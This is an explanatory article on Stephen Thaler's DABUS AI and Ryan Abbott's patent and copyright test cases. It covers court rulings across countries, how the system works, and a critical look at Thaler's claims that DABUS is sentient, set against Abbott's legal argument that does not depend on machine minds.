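# Ryan Abbott, Stephen Thaler and the claim that the DABUS AI is sentient

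## The DABUS cases and the two people behind them

DABUS is an artificial intelligence system that Stephen Thaler, an American physicist and inventor, developed at his Missouri company, Imagination Engines. The name stands for "Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience". In 2018 Thaler applied for patents on a food container and a flashing beacon, and he later named DABUS rather than himself as their inventor. Ryan Abbott, a law professor, leads the Artificial Inventor Project, a group of lawyers who have argued the resulting cases around the world without charge. Nearly every patent office and court that has ruled on the question has decided that an inventor must be human.

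Thaler also believes that DABUS is sentient, meaning that it has feelings or experiences. Abbott's legal argument is about what the machine did.

### Abbott and Thaler

Abbott is a physician as well as a lawyer. In written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Abbott (2023) listed his main post as professor of law and health sciences at the University of Surrey, in England, along with a part-time medical professorship at UCLA and a partnership in a law firm. He became interested in patents after medical school and a law degree from Yale, according to IPWatchdog's *Professor Ryan Abbott on Why Patent Law Should Recognize AI Inventors*. He had noticed scientists using AI to find problems and solutions, and wondered who the inventor was in those cases. He first made the case for recognizing AI inventors at length in a 2016 article, "I Think, Therefore I Invent", and developed it in his book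 *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), where he argues that the law should treat people and AI alike when they do the same thing.

After a doctorate in nuclear physics, Thaler worked for the defence contractor McDonnell Douglas, where he designed neural networks to help grow diamonds with lasers. He left in 1995 to found Imagination Engines, which he built on a design called the Creativity Machine. Weber describes the design in *The inventor who fell in love with his AI*, a 2023 profile for *The Economist*'s magazine *1843*. The machine consists of two neural networks. Random noise disturbs the first so that it produces variations on what it has learned, and the second scores those variations for novelty. If the scores are low, the noise increases. The US defence department paid for work with these machines, and Gillette used one to help devise a toothbrush.

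DABUS is related to the Creativity Machine but has a great many networks instead of two, with noise both within and between them. Each network holds a memory of some piece of the world, and networks that respond to the same thing join into chains. In Thaler's teaching example, a network that has learned wheels links to one that has learned axles. He was fairly modest about the system's scale in an interview for IPWatchdog's *AI Inventorship* (2023), calling DABUS "more of a proof-of-principle experiment conducted by just one person".

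In a 2021 Bloomberg report, reprinted by TechCentral, Abbott said companies weren't willing to test whether a machine could be named as an inventor, because a company that lost would also lose protection for its own product. He enlisted Thaler instead, evidently before October 2018, when the first applications were filed.

It is less clear what exactly Abbott enlisted Thaler to do. According to Bloomberg, Thaler was to build a machine whose main purpose was to invent. Lohr writes in *Can AI Invent?*, a 2023 *New York Times* article, that Thaler agreed to use the technology he already had to generate "a demonstration invention or two". Lohr's version fits the record better, since Thaler's own patent filings refer to a 2015 US publication for a description of how DABUS works. But it is a little hard to reconcile with what Thaler told Weber, that nobody meant DABUS to invent useful products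 and that it did so unprompted. The two accounts could both be true if Thaler left the system running and then looked through its output for something patentable. What he did matters because the case depends on how much the human contributed.

### Inventors, owners and conception

A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to exploit an invention for a limited time, in exchange for publishing how it works. The inventor, who devised the invention and gets credit for it, is often not the owner. Most patents belong to companies, which own them because they employ the inventors.

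Since the inventor and the applicant can be different, the applicant has to show how the right passed from one to the other. Under the European Patent Convention, for example, the right to a patent belongs to the inventor or their "successor in title", someone who has taken over the right by contract, employment or inheritance. This is routine when the inventor is human. A machine can't sign a contract and has no property to pass on, so even an office willing to accept DABUS as the inventor would have to ask how Thaler became the owner. He tried signing an assignment to himself on DABUS's behalf. His lawyers also argued that he owned the inventions just as the owner of a tree owns its fruit.

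In the United States, the test of inventorship is conception. Following a 1929 decision, courts have long held that conception happens in the inventor's mind, when the inventor forms a "definite and permanent idea" of the whole invention in a form that would work. Conception is separate from reduction to practice, which means building the invention and showing that it works. A technician who makes a prototype from somebody else's finished idea has reduced it to practice and is not an inventor.

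In his testimony, Abbott applies this test to the people around an AI system. A programmer who builds a general problem-solver with no specific invention in mind hasn't conceived the resulting invention, any more than an inventor's teachers or parents have. Someone who only tells another person to solve a problem isn't usually an inventor, so a user who does the same with a machine shouldn't be either. A person who picks the one good answer out of many, or who needs real skill to recognize an answer's value, may well qualify. If no human meets the usual test for a patentable invention, Abbott calls it an "AI-generated invention".

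On his account, Thaler could not have named himself as the inventor on the US form. Misstating the inventor can make a US patent unenforceable, and doing so knowingly can be a crime. Other countries require less of an inventor than the United States does, and this difference proved important.

### The container and the beacon

The first invention is a food or drink container whose wall has a fractal profile, a pattern of bumps that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The wall is equally thick throughout, so every pit on the outside is a bulge on the inside. According to the abstract on the Artificial Inventor Project's *Patent* page, the shape lets containers lock together, makes them easier to grip and speeds the flow of heat in or out. Lohr describes the container as a sort of anti-Thermos, good for making iced tea quickly, easy to hold and difficult to drink from. Nobody was yet planning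 to sell it.

The beacon, which the project calls the Neural Flame, is a light for attracting attention in an emergency. It pulses unevenly, about four times a second. The patent abstract specifies a pulse train with a "fractal dimension" of about one-half, which in practice means the flashes come in clusters, with gaps of many different lengths between them. This irregular rhythm is meant to stand out from other lights, to both people and detection systems.

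DABUS's own output was much less detailed than a patent application. Weber quotes its output for the container, which begins "food drink in fractal bottle" and continues with words about surface area, faster heat transfer, convenience and pleasure. Someone had to turn this into a specification with walls, pits and bulges.

### How the applications went in

The project started with the UK Intellectual Property Office because it can make a preliminary check of whether an invention is new, non-obvious and useful before it considers formalities such as who invented it. The project waited until both applications had passed this check before naming DABUS as the inventor and Thaler as the applicant and owner. It could then say that its inventions had met the ordinary standards and that only the identity of the inventor prevented them from being patented.

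Thaler also filed in Europe in the autumn of 2018 and in the United States in July 2019 (Comer, 2021). Later in 2019, the project combined the two inventions in a single international application. Such an application doesn't produce a patent by itself, but the applicant can use it to seek patents from many national offices. The project eventually had applications in 18 jurisdictions, counting the European Patent Office as one.

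### What the offices and courts decided

In 2021, South Africa granted a patent that lists DABUS as the inventor and Thaler as the owner. It is the only full patent naming DABUS that the project has obtained. The grant is weak evidence about the law, because the South African office checks an application's paperwork but doesn't examine its substance.

Thaler won a more considered ruling about a week later in Australia. Justice Beach of the Federal Court held that Australian law allowed an AI inventor, and that Thaler, as DABUS's owner, had the best claim to the patent. A larger bench of the same court reversed the decision in April 2022, and Australia's High Court declined to hear a further appeal. Saudi Arabia first accepted the application and then refused it.

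Thaler has exhausted his appeals in the United States and Britain. In August 2022 the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that an inventor must be an "individual", which in the Patent Act means a natural person, and the Supreme Court refused to take the case in April 2023. The UK Supreme Court ruled against him in December 2023 because an inventor under the British statute must be a natural person, and because the doctrine behind his fruit-of-the-tree argument covers physical things, not intangible ones such as inventions. Japan, Israel and Taiwan have also refused the applications, with no appeal left.

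Once DABUS had been ruled out as inventor, the lawyers tried naming Thaler instead, on the ground that he had caused it to produce the invention. This worked in Germany, where the Federal Court of Justice held in June 2024 that an inventor must be human, but that a human contribution which significantly influenced the result is enough, whatever its type or intensity. The court accepted a form naming Thaler as the person who had induced DABUS to generate the invention, and the application went back to the German patent office for further examination. The Swiss Federal Administrative Court reached a similar conclusion in June 2025, noting that Thaler had trained the system, taken its finished solutions and recognised that they were worth protecting. The project counts both rulings as successes, and they did help Thaler towards a patent, but neither court accepted DABUS as an inventor.

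The same strategy failed in Britain, where the High Court rejected it in September 2025, and then at the European Patent Office. The office had already refused to accept DABUS as an inventor, so Thaler put his own name on a divisional application, a new application split off from an earlier one. He attached a statement that DABUS had conceived of the invention and that he was not an inventor "under traditional criteria". In its decision of 5 February 2026, the appeal board of the European Patent Office (2026) agreed with Thaler that a human can, in principle, be named as inventor of something developed with AI. It dismissed his appeal anyway, because the form named him as inventor while his statement credited DABUS, a contradiction that softer wording did not resolve. At the last stage Thaler offered a form with only his name. The board conceded that this might on its face have solved the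 problem, but held that the offer came too late. The examiners had twice invited him to file a new request, and he had declined.

The patent-law blog Just Patent Law (2026) noted in May that a further divisional application was already on file in Europe. Elsewhere, the project's own list, last updated on 6 March 2026, shows appeals pending in Canada, Brazil, China, South Korea and New Zealand, and applications awaiting examination in India and Singapore. The Indian application doesn't look promising if the aim is still to name DABUS as the inventor. In *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions*, Singh, Sareen and Joshi include India, the United States and the European Union among the places where an inventor must be a natural person.

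### The copyright case

Abbott and Thaler ran a parallel case in American copyright law over "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", a picture of the mouth of a railway tunnel hung with purple flowers. Thaler applied to register the copyright in 2018 or 2019 (lawyers' summaries differ on the year). According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, he described the work as "Created autonomously by machine", listed the machine as its sole author and claimed to own the copyright himself. The Copyright Office refused because the picture had no human author. Thaler sued, and in 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington sided with the office.

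He then asked the Supreme Court to decide whether a work can have copyright if an AI system produces it "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person", in the wording of the Artificial Inventor Project's *Thaler v Perlmutter* page. On 2 March 2026 the court declined to hear the case, without comment. The refusal leaves the appeals court's ruling in place and ends Thaler's claim to the picture, but it doesn't show what the justices think about AI authorship.

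Thaler's application to the Copyright Office named the Creativity Machine, which he designed before DABUS, as the picture's author, but people often credit DABUS instead. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, and Mark Summerfield, in Patentology's *Profile of the Creator of AI ‘Inventor’ DABUS Raises More Questions* (2023), correctly name the Creativity Machine. Weber's profile credits the picture to DABUS, as does Schneider (2026), a lawyer writing about the Supreme Court's decision for the firm Holland & Knight. The mistake may have begun with Thaler rather than the press, since Weber attributes to him the remark that the picture, from 2012, was the first hint of DABUS's creativity.

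## Thaler's claims of sentience and how the press reported them

Thaler makes different claims about the Creativity Machine and DABUS, although both generate ideas from noise. He says the Creativity Machine has a simple forerunner of consciousness, and that DABUS has feelings.

### How the two systems work

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one node affects another. In the 1980s Thaler began destroying the weights of a trained network to see what it would output. He told Weber that on Christmas Eve 1988, a network he was destroying this way produced the line "All men go to good earth in an eternal silent night". He had expected misspellings and jumbled words, because the network only recognized individual characters. Instead it had learned the grammar of Christmas carols and was producing new carols.

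Thaler then found that he could get similar results without destroying anything, by adding random noise, and he wrote a program called Grim Reaper to do it. Most of what a disturbed network produces is useless, so in the Creativity Machine the second network, the critic, picks out the good ideas. It can look for usefulness as well as novelty. The toothbrush project gives a fair idea of the method's range. According to Imagination Engines, the machine varied the number, grouping, angle and stiffness of the bristles. The basic design of bristles on a handle was already centuries old, and the company itself describes the problem as "already half solved".

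Thaler designed DABUS to come up with the bristles and the handle too. The system occupied four computer towers when Weber visited, and Thaler says it has millions of networks. Noise keeps breaking and remaking the links between them, which forms new combinations. A chain of networks that represents an idea then attracts further networks that represent its consequences. In the company's hypothetical example, DABUS links hog whiskers to a bamboo stalk, then extends the chain to scraping teeth, removing food, limiting bacteria and avoiding tooth decay.

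Some networks are "hot buttons", which hold memories of especially important things. When a chain reaches one, the system sends a signal that strengthens or weakens the links. Thaler calls this releasing simulated neurotransmitters. A chain that reaches two rewarding hot buttons is strengthened more. If a chain predicts both good and bad outcomes, the effects cancel and the idea fades. After many rounds, only the ideas that were strengthened most survive.

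Weber saw a camera pointed at screens on which blocky red lines crept across a black background. Ideas form as chains on several computers at once, and the company found that filming pictures of the chains was quicker than passing the data between machines. Other networks scan the pictures for unusual chains, and a "witness" network stores the shapes it detects.

Thaler insists that DABUS does all this without prompts, but people are involved at the beginning and the end. In an interview with the law firm Volpe Koenig in early 2023, he described an initial mentoring period in which the system accepts input, and the firm's write-up calls the hot buttons "predetermined". He told IPWatchdog that once ideas have accumulated, a person can search the witness network with keywords, pictures or sounds. He couldn't say how long DABUS took to reach any particular idea, which might be seconds or years.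 Abbott's test case may have come from an unprompted system through a search of this kind.

### Where Thaler finds feeling

Thaler told Volpe Koenig that sentience is "sensation or feeling that does not involve any kind of reasoning". He says that in people, a perception or thought calls up a string of memories. If one of them matters enough, the brain releases chemicals such as adrenaline or serotonin, and we feel a glow or a sense of dread. He built the hot buttons and simulated neurotransmitters as the computational equivalent. On his account, feeling occurs when a chain of associations reaches a hot button and the whole system responds.

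Thaler had made a similar argument for the Creativity Machine. He described the flow of ideas from its noisy network as the stream of consciousness, and said the critic's response gave the machine a simple "feel" for those ideas. In *The Recent Leap from Conscious to Sentient Machines* (2021), Imagination Engines called this "proto" consciousness and wondered whether it was the kind that humans have or only a rough approximation. The company presented DABUS as the advance that added emotion.

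The announcement was for a journal article, *Vast Topological Learning and Sentient AGI* (Thaler, 2021), in which Thaler set out the theory. In the abstract, he writes that chains of networks "may well suggest" how the brain summarizes and appraises the states of nearly a hundred billion neurons. He adds that the method may also let artificial systems grow to the size of a brain and so achieve "sentient artificial general intelligence". This was a hope about a much larger system, but the company's announcement went further and described the existing DABUS as an "arguably sentient machine".

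The evidence for either version is an analogy. The company asks readers to notice that imagining a pleasant memory slows and orders their thoughts, while imagining a very unpleasant one makes them race. It then describes a mechanism in DABUS that it considers equivalent. Neither the abstract nor the announcement mentions a test that DABUS could have failed, or a way to distinguish a machine that feels dread from one that only weakens some links.

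This is a serious gap, because machine learning systems commonly strengthen whatever leads to a good outcome. Programs that learn to play games by trial and error do this, and few people would conclude from this alone that they enjoy winning. Calling the signal a neurotransmitter doesn't change what it does. Thaler could answer that human feelings are also just signals that serve a function, and he seems to believe something like this. "I'm a machine," he told Weber. "It's a machine." Plenty of philosophers would agree with him about people, but they would still want to know whether the mechanism in DABUS is enough like the one in a brain, and a general resemblance doesn't settle that.

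### From a patent story to a sentience story

Thaler's claim predates his lawsuits, so he didn't invent it to help them. He published papers about consciousness and his machines in 2012 and 2014. The APA Newsletter on Philosophy and Computers (2017) listed a talk by him, titled with the full name of DABUS, for a session on machine consciousness at a 2018 philosophy conference. He filed the first patent applications in October 2018.

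The news coverage that began in August 2019 was nevertheless about law. It followed a University of Surrey press release, *World first patent applications filed for inventions generated solely by artificial intelligence*, in which Butler (2019) described DABUS as one system of networks that generates ideas and a second that detects their consequences. BBC News published *AI system 'should be recognised as inventor'* the same day. The article gave most of its space to Abbott, who warned that the intellectual property system would stop working if AI became the normal way to invent, and to a European Patent Office spokeswoman, who called AI a tool for human inventors. It didn't spell out what DABUS stands for or mention sentience, but it touched on Thaler's interest in the mind by reporting that the beacon's rhythm mimics the brain activity that accompanies new ideas.

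Other papers reported the story the same way, judging by the headlines the Artificial Inventor Project lists on its site. The *Financial Times* ran the headline "Patent agencies challenged to accept AI inventor", and the *Wall Street Journal* asked whether an AI system could be given a patent. Most of these reporters presumably relied on what Abbott's team had told them.

One small publication, AAI Foresight's newsletter *Toward Artificial Sentience, Significant Futures Work, and more* (2019), did lead with sentience. It covered a different patent, which the US patent office had just granted to Thaler for DABUS itself. Imagination Engines describes that patent as introducing "the concept of machine sentience". The grant isn't evidence of sentience, because patent examiners don't check whether a machine has feelings.

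Thaler's own view reached a wider audience in the summer of 2021, after Justice Beach ruled in his favour in Australia. EducationCareer's *Inventive AI accepted* quotes a statement in which he said the cases had been "more of a philosophical battle". He wanted to convince people that his systems were good models of "cognition, creativity, sentience, and consciousness". He said DABUS's patent-worthy inventions were "further evidence that the system 'walks and talks' just like a conscious human brain".

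This argument is weak even on Thaler's own terms. A patentable invention is new and useful. To conclude that a conscious brain produced it, Thaler must also claim that nothing less could have. But his Creativity Machine had already helped to design a successful toothbrush, and he credited that machine with only a primitive sort of consciousness.

By 2023 Thaler was making the claim in almost every interview. In March he gave an online talk to computing societies in Chicago. His abstract, in IEEE's *The Non-protoplasmic Sentience Driving DABUS* (2023), describes simulated "jolts" of anxiety or pleasure. In May he told IPWatchdog that DABUS had come to its ideas "driven by its own subjective feelings (i.e., sentience)". He said that ChatGPT lies dormant when nobody is using it, while DABUS goes on contemplating.

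In the interviews, Thaler says that feeling was a cause of the inventions. This is a bolder claim than the one from 2021, that the inventions were evidence of a mind. It also gives a reader who doubts that DABUS is sentient some reason to doubt Thaler's account of how the container and the beacon came about.

Journalists also had new reasons to ask about sentience, although the lawsuits had hardly changed. In 2022 Google fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer who said that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient, and ChatGPT came out at the end of that year. Both Weber and the Volpe Koenig interviewer compare Thaler with Lemoine.

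### Weber's profile in *1843*

Weber spent several days with Thaler in St Louis in October 2022, and *1843* published the profile the following April. It is mainly about Thaler's attachment to his machine. He told Weber that DABUS has feelings and might even be lonely, and he described his bond with it as that between father and child. Weber also reports that Thaler believes DABUS has dreams, sensory experiences and a stream of consciousness. At one point Thaler wondered whether a more powerful DABUS was communicating with him from the future, and Weber told him the idea was rather far-fetched.

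Weber asked Thaler why he hadn't put his own name on the patent forms. Thaler mentioned the legal risk of naming the wrong inventor, but he cared more about honesty. He thought it would be wrong to take credit for ideas that DABUS had come up with by itself. "It's speciesism," he said of the rules that kept DABUS from being named as the inventor. "Discriminating against machines."

The word comes from animal ethics, where it means giving a creature's interests less weight because of its species. A machine that feels nothing has no interests to discount, so the charge depends on DABUS being sentient. Thaler's point about honesty holds either way, because claiming credit for work a machine really did is just as dishonest if the machine has no inner life.

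On his porch, Thaler told Weber that he couldn't rule out that he was projecting himself onto the machine and that its sentience was a delusion. But he soon moved on, saying, "Some people don't seem conscious to me."

Weber sought an outside view from Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness. Koch called most arguments for AI sentience "complete nonsense". He said we can judge an AI by what it does, but "consciousness is not about doing, it's about being". He had looked through Thaler's website and said it made his "BS detectors scream".

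Koch hadn't examined DABUS, but his objection doesn't depend on its details. If consciousness isn't a matter of what a system does, then neither a patentable container nor a mechanism that does the job of a neurotransmitter is evidence for it. Philosophers have argued about that premise for decades, and someone who thinks a mind is whatever does the right things will reject it. The weaker objection, that Thaler hasn't shown that DABUS does the right things, is harder to avoid.

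Andreas Mershin, an MIT physicist, was more sympathetic. He and Thaler work together at Scentient, a company that uses AI to detect cancer by smell, so he has a stake in the technology and knows it first-hand. Mershin wished that Thaler would spend less time on his legal crusades. He told Weber that the insistence that the machines are conscious distracts people from what the technology can do. Weber similarly thought Thaler was more excited about artificial sentience than about diagnosing cancer.

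Weber is rightly sceptical that DABUS is conscious, but less sceptical about its performance. He reports that it can detect prostate cancer from urine samples with over 95% accuracy and that it earns 1% a day in simulated stock trading. A return of 1% a day would multiply an investment about twelvefold in a year of trading, which would be extraordinary for a system running on four computer towers in a suburban office. Weber gives no source for the trading claim.

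### Bedingfield's article in *Wired*

Will Bedingfield's article for *Wired*, published on 31 August 2023, focused on Thaler's motives. Its headline described him as the inventor behind a rush of copyright suits who was trying to show that his bot was sentient. Techdirt's *Filing Bogus Copyright & Patent Claims On Your Not-Actually-Sentient AI* quotes long passages from the article.

Thaler seemed exasperated that journalists kept asking about the law. He told Bedingfield that he had built "the most capable AI paradigm in the world" and that its sentience drove it to invent. He said wealthy companies such as Google had kept the public debate on their own machines. Bedingfield writes that Thaler saw the patent and copyright suits as one way to publicize DABUS's sentience and get people thinking about the rights of a new species. Thaler compared the choice between the legal story and the scientific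 one to "Perry Mason versus Albert Einstein" (Mason is a fictional lawyer). He thought people might enjoy the courtroom drama but should care about the science.

The remark about publicity is Bedingfield's paraphrase, and Thaler's own words are a little milder. "Here I am building a system capable of sentience and consciousness," he said, and Abbott "gave me the opportunity to tell the world about it". He also called Abbott's project a good cause and said he was proud to be part of it, though he disagreed with Abbott about how autonomous DABUS was. Techdirt concluded that Thaler more or less admits he doesn't care about the patents and copyrights, but the quotations don't support that, because he could want them as well as an audience.

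Thaler had already described the cases as a philosophical battle two years earlier. Blaszczyk's *Impossibility of Artificial Inventors* traces that comment to an Australian ABC report. Anyone who read it could have known what he hoped to get from the litigation. Bedingfield put the point in a headline, in a magazine that many more people in technology read.

Bedingfield balanced Thaler's claims with a quote from Matthew Sag, a law professor, who said that if there was a sentient AI on the planet, "it's definitely not this". Sag is an expert on copyright rather than consciousness, so his comment is weaker evidence about DABUS than Koch's.

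### Since 2023

Thaler continued to claim that DABUS was sentient after the two articles. In January 2024 he told *Art in America* that he didn't know whether DABUS was an inventor or an artist, which was awkward because his lawyers had spent more than five years arguing that it was an inventor. "It's more like a sentient, artificial being," he said, and added that he questioned "the artificial part".

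Abbott took a different approach when he filed Thaler's copyright petition with the US Supreme Court in October 2025. According to the opening passage of IPWatchdog's *Thaler Tells SCOTUS Refusing Copyright to AI-Generated Works Endangers Photo Copyrights, Too* (2025), he argued that copyright requires originality and that the Copyright Office was wrong to require humanity. A machine without feelings could produce something original in this sense. Because the petition is a lawyer's document, it is poor evidence of whether Thaler himself has changed his mind.

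## Abbott's argument for machine inventors without machine minds

Abbott worked out his argument before the DABUS cases began. In *I Think, Therefore I Invent* (2016), he wrote that AI had been producing inventive output for decades, and that in some cases the computer rather than a person met the requirements for inventorship. The argument he later took to patent offices goes roughly like this:

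1. A machine has produced a patentable invention by doing the work that would make a person its inventor.
2. No human did enough of that work to be the inventor.
3. Patents on such inventions would reward the people who build, own and use inventive machines, and society would get more inventions as a result.
4. So the law should allow the patent, let the applicant name the machine as the inventor, and give the patent to the machine's owner.

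Abbott's argument doesn't depend on the machine having a mind or anything like a person's inner life. In comments to the US patent office, Abbott (2019) defined an AI-generated invention as one that an AI produces in circumstances where the AI, "if a natural person, would be a patent inventor". The test is whether a person who did what the machine did would deserve credit as the inventor.

Abbott was more explicit in a July 2020 statement to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. The claim that an AI had invented something was controversial, but Abbott (2020) said it shouldn't be. He said it didn't require artificial general intelligence (a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can) or "that an AI be like a person".

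### Inventions without a human inventor

Abbott's best example comes from Siemens and doesn't involve Thaler. In WIPO's *Intellectual Property and Artificial Intelligence*, a podcast about *The Reasonable Robot*, he described an industrial design that Siemens wanted to patent. Its engineers had given an AI publicly available information and a well-known goal, and the AI produced an obviously valuable design. None of the engineers would sign as the inventor because they felt they had done nothing inventive, so Siemens got no patent. Their refusal is some evidence that no person invented the design, since Siemens had good reason to want one of them to sign, although an engineer's idea of inventing isn't the legal test.

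The 2016 article, which Abbott attached to his comments, relies more on the word of people who built the machines. Thaler's second patent, from 1998, names Thaler as the inventor, but he says the Creativity Machine invented it. He later told Weber that it would be dishonest to name himself as the inventor of something a machine invented, but if his account of the 1998 patent is right, he had already done so. John Koza, a computer scientist, makes a similar claim about a 2005 patent on an industrial controller, which was produced by software that imitates evolution. His lawyers advised his team to consider themselves the inventors anyway.

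### Whom the patent rewards

Abbott told the patent office that "machines do not care about patents", but that the people who build, own and use them do. Drugs are the clearest case, because most of the cost of a new medicine comes from clinical testing after a person or machine has found the molecule. A company that can't get a patent may decide not to pay for the tests.

Techdirt objected in 2023 that AI doesn't need to profit from anything, and that patents stop other people from using what it invents. Abbott agrees with the first point. The second applies to patents in general. In 2016 he had conceded that patents create monopolies and can block later research, and that people might build inventive machines even without patents, out of curiosity or for their reputations. He still thought the extra money would probably produce more inventions, though he admitted that quantitative evidence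 was lacking. This is the most speculative step in his argument, and it would be just as speculative if DABUS were sentient.

Abbott did not base his argument on labour theory or personality theory, two other justifications for intellectual property that would fit a sentient machine better. Labour theory holds that people have a natural right to the fruits of their work, and personality theory holds that they create to fulfil a human need. Abbott wrote that neither supports computer inventors, because computers can't own property, "invent because they are instructed to invent", and wouldn't be offended by what others did with their inventions.

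The legal scholar Ralph Clifford, whom Abbott cites, had argued that anything computers generate autonomously should belong to the public unless AI becomes conscious in a way that lets it respond to incentives. Abbott instead considers the incentives of the machine's owner, so his argument doesn't require the machine to have any motives.

### Why name the machine

In written answers to a US senator, Abbott (2023) said that Congress could let applicants name the AI's owner, a corporation or nobody as the inventor, instead of the AI. Any of these would let the owner have a patent, so the point about incentives doesn't show that anyone should name DABUS.

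Abbott has two main reasons for preferring to name the machine as the inventor. He thinks the public should know how an invention came about, and he wants to stop people from taking credit for work they haven't done. On the WIPO podcast, he imagined owning an AI that invents 10,000 new drugs. If he listed himself as the inventor of them all, he would become the most prolific pharmaceutical researcher in history just for telling a machine to solve a problem.

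Abbott argues that false credit of this kind would devalue the work of people who really do invent. He doesn't think it would wrong the machine, which "has no interest in being acknowledged". Thaler, by contrast, treats DABUS as the victim when he complains about speciesism.

These are good reasons not to put a false human name on the form, but weaker reasons to put a machine's name there. An applicant could be just as candid by listing no inventor and stating that an AI made the invention. Abbott himself proposed in 2019 that applicants be required to disclose when an AI has done an inventor's work. He also argues, more practically, that naming the AI helps to settle who owns the result.

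### Accession

For ownership, Abbott relied on accession, the rule of property law that you own what your property produces. The Artificial Inventor Project gives the examples of fruit from a tree, calves from a cow, paintings from a 3D printer and bitcoin from a mining system. On the WIPO podcast, Abbott used an example closer to the case. He argued that if his 3D printer makes a beverage container, he owns the container, so if his AI designs one, he should own the design. The UK Supreme Court refused to take this step from owning the object to owning the design.

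Accession doesn't depend on whether the property is sentient. Most people think cows are sentient, yet a farmer who owns a cow also owns its calf. So even if Thaler were right that DABUS is sentient, Abbott's argument for ownership would be unchanged, unless the law also gave sentient machines rights of their own.

Abbott told the patent office that an AI "cannot legally assign an invention", so ownership of the invention should go directly to the AI's owner. That makes Thaler's assignment to himself on DABUS's behalf a little odd.

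Abbott favored giving patents to the computer's owner rather than its user because of incentives. IBM let many outside developers use Watson, its question-answering system. He argued that if those users got the patents on whatever Watson invented, IBM might restrict access to Watson. Giving the patent to whoever first recognized the invention would be worse, since that person might be an intern or a visitor to someone's house.

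Wen Xie, who interviewed Thaler for IPWatchdog, thought that automatic ownership would produce "lost inventors". Radiologists had adapted BERT, a language model from Google, to classify their reports, and she asked whether it would be fair for Google to own whatever they invented with it. Abbott would presumably answer that ownership is only a default, which the parties can change by contract. He also accepts that users might own the results when the software is open-source and has no clear owner.

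### Conception without a mind

The US test of conception refers to the inventor's mind. Abbott admitted in 2016 that this language was a barrier, and he answered it in a section headed "It Does Not Matter Whether Computers Think".

Abbott begins with the Patent Act, which doesn't mention a mental act. He says courts have discussed mental activity largely to decide when someone made an invention, not whether it was inventive.

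He then argues that nobody can say what a mental-act rule would require of a machine. If the machine only has to go through a process that ends in something creative, some machines already do. If it has to imitate human thought, it isn't clear how closely. Abbott writes that Thaler has "argued eloquently" that the Creativity Machine imitates the architecture of the brain. Watson's more conventional design combines logical deduction with huge databases. Abbott sees no good reason to allow patents on the Creativity Machine's inventions and refuse them on Watson's, and he doubts that patent offices could tell such designs apart. This is the closest his legal argument comes to Thaler's theory of the mind, which he raises to show why it shouldn't matter.

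Abbott follows Alan Turing here. In 1950 Turing, a founder of computer science, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with whether a person could tell a machine's answers from a human's. Abbott points out that patent offices already run a similar test. They read a description of an invention and decide whether it is obvious, and in Koza's case the examiner did not know that a computer had produced it.

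He said much the same about *The Reasonable Robot* on the WIPO podcast. He argued that we don't really know what it means to think, and that it doesn't matter much if we want the law to encourage more useful inventions. He wouldn't mind if one came from "a room full of monkeys on typewriters". He mentioned British copyright law as evidence that the law can work without settling the question, since it explicitly protects computer-generated works regardless of what is in a machine's mind.

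Abbott's last argument is historical. In 1941 the US Supreme Court said that a patentable device must reveal a "flash of creative genius". Lower courts took this to mean that the inventor had to have the idea suddenly rather than reach it through long work, and Congress abolished the test in 1952. Abbott concludes that patentability should depend on the invention, not on the mental process behind it.

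The history supports Abbott less than he suggests. Congress decided that the way someone arrives at an invention shouldn't affect whether it deserves a patent, but that didn't remove the need for a human inventor, and the courts kept the test of conception. A judge could agree that slow thinking is as good as a flash of genius and still require that a person do the thinking. Abbott knew he was asking for a new reading of the law, and he compared it to the Supreme Court's 1980 decision to allow patents on genetically modified organisms, which Congress hadn't considered either.

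Even if an inventor doesn't need a mind, DABUS may not qualify as one, because its output for the container was so sketchy. Abbott told the patent office that DABUS had combined basic concepts into a complex idea that it "self-identified as novel and salient". Someone who fully accepts his view of minds could still suspect that the idea became definite only when people read the output and wrote the specification. A commenter on the IPWatchdog interview raised a similar doubt about machine-designed molecules, asking whether conception happens only when someone puts the inventive concept into words.

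### AI legal neutrality

In *The Reasonable Robot*, Abbott extends this approach to the law in general. He calls the principle AI legal neutrality. In *Me, myself & AI*, Korenberg and Hamer quote him as saying the law shouldn't discriminate between AI and human behaviour "without good reason".

Abbott's examples are about what is good for people, though the word "discriminate" may remind readers of Thaler's charge of speciesism. He told Korenberg and Hamer that a pedestrian just doesn't want to be run over, so it makes little sense to hold human drivers and self-driving cars to different standards of liability. A campaigner for machine rights would be unlikely to want neutrality in tax, because it would take away an advantage that machines already have. A British law firm pays National Insurance contributions for a human associate but not for software that replaces one, which encourages the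 firm to automate even when the software is no better.

Abbott wants the law to treat work by humans and machines equally, but this neutrality doesn't extend to an inventor's rewards. In his view, a machine can't own a patent the way a human inventor can.

### Two conclusions from the same inventions

Abbott and Thaler both start from the claim that DABUS came up with the container and the beacon. Abbott concludes that the inventions should be patentable, while Thaler concludes that DABUS works like a conscious brain. Neither argues that DABUS must be an inventor because it is sentient.

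Thaler came closest to linking DABUS's feelings to its inventorship in his IPWatchdog interview, where he remarked on them and then called DABUS "the sole creator". But when Xie asked why he didn't credit the person who trained the system, he didn't mention feelings. He said that his parents and teachers had trained him too, and that nobody had asked him to name his ancestors "back to Adam and Eve" on a patent application. Abbott makes the same comparison with parents and teachers.

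Proof that DABUS feels nothing would therefore refute Thaler but not affect Abbott's argument. Both men's positions would be weaker if someone proved that a person had actually come up with the container.

### What "autonomous" meant

Abbott and Thaler disagreed in public about how independent DABUS was. In the 2023 *Wired* interview, which Techdirt quotes at length, Abbott complained that the coverage had focused too much on the machine's autonomy. He said "autonomous" meant that the machine was "executing the traditional elements of authorship", not that it had come into existence and switched itself on without human help. He saw no legal difference between Thaler's machine and someone asking Midjourney, an image generator, for a picture of a squirrel on a bicycle.

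Thaler said he probably disagreed "a little bit". He pointed out that with a tool like Midjourney, a human is dictating. According to *Wired*, he said that DABUS takes no human input: "My stuff just sits and contemplates and contemplates."

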